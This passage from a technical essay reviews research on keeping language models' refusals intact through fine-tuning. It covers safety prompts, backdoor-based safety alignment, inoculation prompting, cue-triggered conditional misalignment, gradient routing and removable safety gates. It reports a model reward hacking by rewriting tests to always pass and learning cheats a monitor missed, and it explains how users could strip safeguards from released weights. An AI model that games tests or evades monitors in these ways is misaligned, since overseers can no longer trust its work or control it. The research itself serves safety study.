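Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning was the worst choice, even though it seems the most careful. Fine-tuning weakened refusal most for prompts in the same format as the training data, so a model that had seen the safety prompt above thousands of maths solutions no longer responded to it as a warning. The prompt kept most of its effect when it was left out of fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

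GSM-Danger is the closest test so far of the maths tutor's hardest case, a dangerous question phrased as a word problem. When the safety prompt was present in both training and use, adding 2,483 ordinary refusals to the training data lowered attack success on DirectHarm4 to 2.5%, but 12% of the GSM-Danger requests still succeeded. With the same refusals added, leaving the safety prompt out of training and including it only in use lowered the GSM-Danger rate to 4%. Changing the prompt therefore helped with a kind of request missing from the added refusals, which protected against the kinds they did include.

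A related method uses a secret prompt as the context. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), the provider mixes safety examples into the customer's data and puts the secret prompt in front of each one. This deliberately creates a backdoor that makes the model safer, because the model learns to associate the prompt with refusing harmful requests. The provider then adds the prompt to every user request. Adding it to a model that had not trained with it brought no improvement, so the protection came from the learned association.

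Both methods rely on the provider to add the right words to each request. They need no detector, because the safety context is always on and the model still has to recognise harmful requests itself. They also don't repair the damage that fine-tuning does to safety training. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model without a safety prompt and then tested it without one. It answered 11% of the DirectHarm4 requests harmfully, compared with 2.75% before fine-tuning.

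### Behaviour that waits for its context

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to the training data that asks for that behaviour, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. In their simplest example, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

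Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the model expect a Spanish answer, so the error on the Spanish words is small and training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The same method worked on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. For three different datasets, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced this misbehaviour, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. However, other instructions, such as telling the model that it writes insecure code, could bring the broad misbehaviour back.

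Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for this problem in inoculation and two more common remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless conversations, and training on harmless conversations afterwards. Each remedy looked successful on the usual eight open-ended questions. The researchers then added a cue that resembled the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

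| Treatment of the insecure code | Model | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Diluted to 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Followed by 10,000 harmless examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Requested for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Later training on harmless data nearly removed the behaviour, while dilution mostly hid it. In another experiment, models were trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes, and behaved normally until the conversation turned to the sea. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip, but none when asked about a road trip.

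With inoculation, the cue can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler in a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time in that format. They then inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the persona almost vanished when there was no system prompt, but it returned nearly every time when the instruction was present. It also often returned when the model was told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back.

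Two changes to the training reduced the problem. After training on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses that included written reasoning lowered its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These results may help explain why Anthropic, which uses inoculation in training Claude, reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's models write their own training answers and reason before answering, but its tests also left out the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, which would remove the dependence on context by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it does without it.

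These experiments confirm that a language model can keep two sets of habits and switch between them without a built-in gate. But the model learns for itself which contexts call for which habits, and the boundary may not be where the provider intended. With a fixed mask, the provider at least knows what triggers the switch. A provider that relies on learned context needs to test refusal with the customer's own format, system prompt and typical tasks, as well as with standard lists of harmful requests.

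### Harm that the request does not reveal

All three detectors classify a prompt before the model answers it, and their published tests use only single requests. A pupil could ask the tutor which household chemicals react violently, then how pressure builds up in a closed pipe, then what quantities to use. Each question might score low, even though together they amount to a request the tutor should decline. A provider could run the detector on the whole conversation at every turn, but nobody has shown that a gate trained on single prompts would recognise the pattern. CLEAR also keeps the same score for an entire answer, so it cannot react if a harmless-looking prompt leads the model into dangerous detail halfway through. The paper lists multi-turn attacks among the risks it doesn't address.

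A provider could add a second check on the model's answers, as many external filters do. This would catch some of the harm that develops during a conversation, but it would require more computation and make the user wait longer for the answer.

Other failures begin with a harmless request. A gate that responds to risky requests would stay nearly closed for the ordinary questions that reveal emergent misalignment, so it would barely change the customer's model's answers. It would also do little about a coding assistant that inserts security flaws into ordinary programs, or a medical assistant that has become more likely to invent facts. On Llama, CLEAR left one measure of truthfulness almost unchanged, at 52.6% compared with 52.5% for the original, while full safety fine-tuning lowered it to 48.3%. Leaving truthfulness unchanged is a benefit when the underlying model is sound, but if a customer's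 fine-tuning had made the model less truthful, the same gate would leave that problem in place.

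## Deciding during training which data may change which weights

A detector selects which part of an already trained model should run. A developer can also choose, during training, which weights each example may change. The searches for safety neurons, layers and weight directions found at best a partial separation, but controlling the updates might create the separate parts that gating needs.

### A mask for every example

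Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this technique in *Gradient Routing*. Each training example carries its own mask, which determines the weights that the example can update. Suppose a batch contains one biology text and one cookery text. In the simplest version, the update to a single weight $w$ is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\bigl(m_{\text{bio}}\,g_{\text{bio}}+m_{\text{cook}}\,g_{\text{cook}}\bigr),$$

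where $g_{\text{bio}}$ and $g_{\text{cook}}$ are the gradients from the two texts, $m_{\text{bio}}$ and $m_{\text{cook}}$ are their masks for this weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. Let the gradients be 2 and −1 and the step size 0.1. Ordinary training sets both masks to 1 and lowers the weight by 0.1. If the developer wants biology to stay out of this part of the network, $m_{\text{bio}}$ is 0, only the cookery text counts, and the weight rises by 0.1. Weights in the region reserved for biology have $m_{\text{bio}}=1$. Unlike in XdG, the whole network still runs on both texts.

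Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model that learned to write children's stories. They wanted to confine everything it learned about forests and trees, which appeared in a fifth of the stories, to a set of neurons they could remove. They added these neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, they reduced or reversed the updates to the original neurons in those layers. They then deleted the added neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories.

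When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption. Units that learn from labelled forest stories also help to predict the unlabelled ones. The model then makes smaller errors on those, so training teaches its other units less about forests. The method also made the model worse at predicting all the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data the researchers routed. When all the forest stories had labels, leaving them out of the training data made the ability to predict them hardest to restore by retraining.

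In a larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, the separation was rough. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had also been using them for general text. The researchers then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two virology examples to try to restore its knowledge of virology. Afterward, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The deletion had removed some knowledge specific to virology, but this was a small part of the total damage.

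### Cleaner removal in larger models

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the method stricter. Its version, selective gradient masking, blocks updates to the weights themselves, whereas the original blocked gradients at chosen activations and let some updates through. It also trains the rest of the network to work without the removable region. The rules for a model that should lose its knowledge of biology are as follows.

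| Training text | Does the biology region run? | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Yes | Biology region only |
| Labelled as something else | No | Everything except the biology region |
| Unlabelled | Yes | All |

The first experiment measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the wrong weights. A model with 64 million parameters learned stories in English and Spanish, and the goal was to remove the Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

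They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. General knowledge suffered about as much as if training had used 5% or 6% less computation. To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned the model on biology articles mixed with other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed after training by a standard unlearning method recovered it in 50 steps.

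A successor, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), adds one small module per sensitive subject to every feedforward block. The main model had 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The largest model had five billion parameters. Virology text always updates the virology module, but it updates the shared weights only half the time. The provider can then switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

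Roland and colleagues score how well a subject has been removed by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that subject as well as the tested model does. Lower scores mean better removal. With half of the labels missing, their method scored 0.60, while training without the labelled texts scored 0.85. With complete labels, both scored about the same as a much simpler method, which trains a LoRA adapter for each subject on top of a model that never saw any of them. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened with model size, but only relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Roland and colleagues note that larger models still predicted the removed subjects better than smaller models did.

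All of these experiments shaped the model during pretraining, but models learn to refuse later. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### Routing a habit instead of a subject

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolate a behaviour in existing models, so their work is closer to the problem of refusal. The behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing a short program and a test for it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. A monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

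The researchers gave the model two new adapters, one to keep and one to throw away. Answers that the monitor flagged updated only the disposable adapter, at double strength, and other answers updated both. At the same time, they trained the other adapter by itself on programming problems that offered no way to cheat. At the end, they deleted the disposable adapter.

Penalising flagged answers instead taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed, which it did in about 26% of its answers. Using the same two adapters without routing left cheating at about 22%. With routing, cheating fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles solved honestly rose about 16 percentage points above the starting model's. In a version for supervised training, a model with 32 billion parameters never cheated, even under prompts meant to encourage it, and solved as many programming tasks as one trained on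 perfectly filtered data.

A habit can therefore collect in parameters that a developer adds during fine-tuning, even when the labels miss some forms of it. Adding parameters avoids relying on idle units, which are scarce in a dense model. However, the researchers were isolating a bad habit so that they could delete it.

### Something to delete and something to keep

Most users never need a model's detailed knowledge of virology, so a provider can leave that module off by default. The ability to refuse, however, has to be available in every conversation. A developer could still use this method by routing all safety examples to a refusal module, keeping that module on permanently, and freezing it whenever a customer fine-tunes the rest of the model. This resembles the maths tutor with safety units kept active alongside it, except that here the units were trained specifically for safety.

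Some of the evidence would carry over to this design. It shows that a small region can hold most of what a model learns from chosen data, and that the arrangement works with incomplete labels and in models of useful size. Labels would be easier to get here, since a developer knows which examples belong to safety training.

The resistance to relearning would carry over much less to a refusal module. Those tests show that an ability stays gone after deletion because the remaining weights never properly learned it. A refusal module would instead have to keep working while the rest of the model changes, and those changes could outweigh it or shift its inputs. None of the four papers tested whether a module that is kept still works after the rest of the model is fine-tuned on new data.

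Isolating refusal in one module could even make it more fragile. If routing worked perfectly, the rest of the model would never have learned to refuse, and anyone who deleted the module would have a fluent model that complies with everything. In *SafeEvo*, switching off less than 1% of a model already removed most of its refusals. A safeguard is harder to remove when it is spread widely through the model, whereas developers want dangerous knowledge to be easy to remove.

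A more natural use of routing in customer fine-tuning is to send the updates from suspicious examples to a disposable adapter, which the provider deletes before the model goes into service. Discarding those examples would be easier, but with routing, absorption might also draw the effect of harmful examples that the provider's filter missed into the adapter. This could help a company whose customer logs contain a few bad answers. It offers little for harmless data, because nobody knows how to label the examples that weaken refusal, and even Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples weakened it.

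### A layer that blocks harmful gradients

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose building the mask into the model. A provider would release the model with most weights open to training and a small, locked safety component after the last transformer layer. The component leaves the model's answers unchanged but is meant to stop the gradients of harmful examples from reaching the layers below.

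To build it, the provider runs about a hundred harmful questions and answers through the model and collects the residual stream $h$ at the end of the network. It then finds directions that these vectors hardly use, much as GuardSpace does, and forms a matrix $W$ that projects onto them. For each new training example, the gate computes

$$r=\frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and sets the gradient to zero if $r$ is at or below a threshold. Suppose the vectors had two entries and the harmful ones all lay along the first axis. $W$ would then keep only the second entry. A harmful example at (3, 0) has a ratio of 0, so the gate blocks it, and a harmless one at (3, 4) has a ratio of 0.8 and passes. In the real models the margins are much finer, with thresholds between 0.0004 and 0.005.

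Huang and colleagues derive the gate from a "cubic layer", which multiplies $h$ by the number $hWh^{\top}$. The layer's gradient is zero when $hW$ is zero. Another layer undoes the multiplication to keep the model's answers the same. But two operations that cancel in the forward pass also cancel in the gradient, as long as the gradient is calculated through both as usual. The protection in practice must therefore come from the threshold rule.

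They fine-tuned the last five layers of two models on harmful examples alone. The table shows attack success rates, and the last column gives the share of harmless examples whose gradients the gate lets through.

| Model and harmful data | Before | After, no gate | After, with gate | Harmless examples passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 4% | 100% |
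| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 3.5% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 7% | 79% |

The identical figures before and after are less impressive than they look, because if the gate blocks every example in a dataset, the layers below it don't change and the fine-tuned model is the same as the released one. The experiment also made complete blocking very likely. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, Huang and colleagues used the same 100 examples to build the gate and to attack the model. For BeaverTails, they built the gate from 100 examples and used another 100 to set the threshold. They set it high enough to cover every harmful example they had, which is why the gate also blocked a fifth to a third of the harmless BeaverTails examples.

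The method also has trouble covering many kinds of harm. Each new harmful example leaves fewer unused directions, and none remained after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. The gate can cover more examples if it also accepts directions that harmful examples use only slightly. With Qwen3-14B and BeaverTails, a gate built from 200 harmful examples and required to block 95% of them still let through all the harmless data for training. With 500 examples, it let through a little over 60%.

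Training on data unlike the data used to set the gate's fixed threshold can move the residual stream away from that threshold. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B. At a low learning rate, the gate hardly changed. At the rate used in their main experiments, it still blocked all harmful examples but passed only 59% of harmless ones. At a rate about seven times higher, it blocked nothing. A customer could therefore disable the gate by accident by choosing a high learning rate.

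Even a perfect gate of this kind would not help the maths tutor. The tutor's worked solutions are harmless, so the gate lets their gradients through, but training on harmless examples can also weaken refusal. Huang and colleagues continued training on Alpaca and found that the gate could still tell harmful examples from harmless ones, but they did not report whether the models still refused. Setting an example's gradient to zero has much the same effect as removing the example from the data, so for a provider that runs the training itself, the gate amounts to a data filter based on the model's internal state.

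### Who can remove the gate

In provider-run fine-tuning, the provider's software computes the gradients and applies the masks, so the customer can't switch them off. Once a provider releases the weights, the user's own software does the training, so the user can leave the masks out. *Gradient Immunity* assumes an attacker who may choose the data, the training algorithm and the settings, but may not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the locked component. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the component with neighbouring layers to make it harder to cut out, and they describe their work on this as preliminary. The threshold rule is particularly vulnerable to removal because it acts only during training and the model answers just as well without it.

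A different approach changes the weights so that further training becomes slow or unstable. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a defence in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and found that ordinary fine-tuning, over a wide range of learning rates, broke the model before it learned anything harmful. The defence left the model's answers before fine-tuning almost unaffected. But it resists training on every kind of data, so the company could not fine-tune the protected model to make its maths tutor either.

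Rosati and colleagues also proved that a user who has all the weights and understands the defence can restore normal training with only a proportional increase in the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own, though not every conceivable safeguard. These defences therefore cannot guarantee protection against a determined attacker. The researchers call such protection security and distinguish it from safety, by which they mean preventing accidents among users who are not trying to defeat the defence. Slowing training can still help with safety.

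Deleting knowledge before release is harder for users to undo. If a provider removes the virology module and publishes the rest, the user must teach the model virology again. A refusal module works only if it is in the released file, where the user can delete it. To keep such a module in place, a provider would need some control over the machine or software that runs the model. Rosati and colleagues suggest future work on forms of encryption and on hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies the software running on it.
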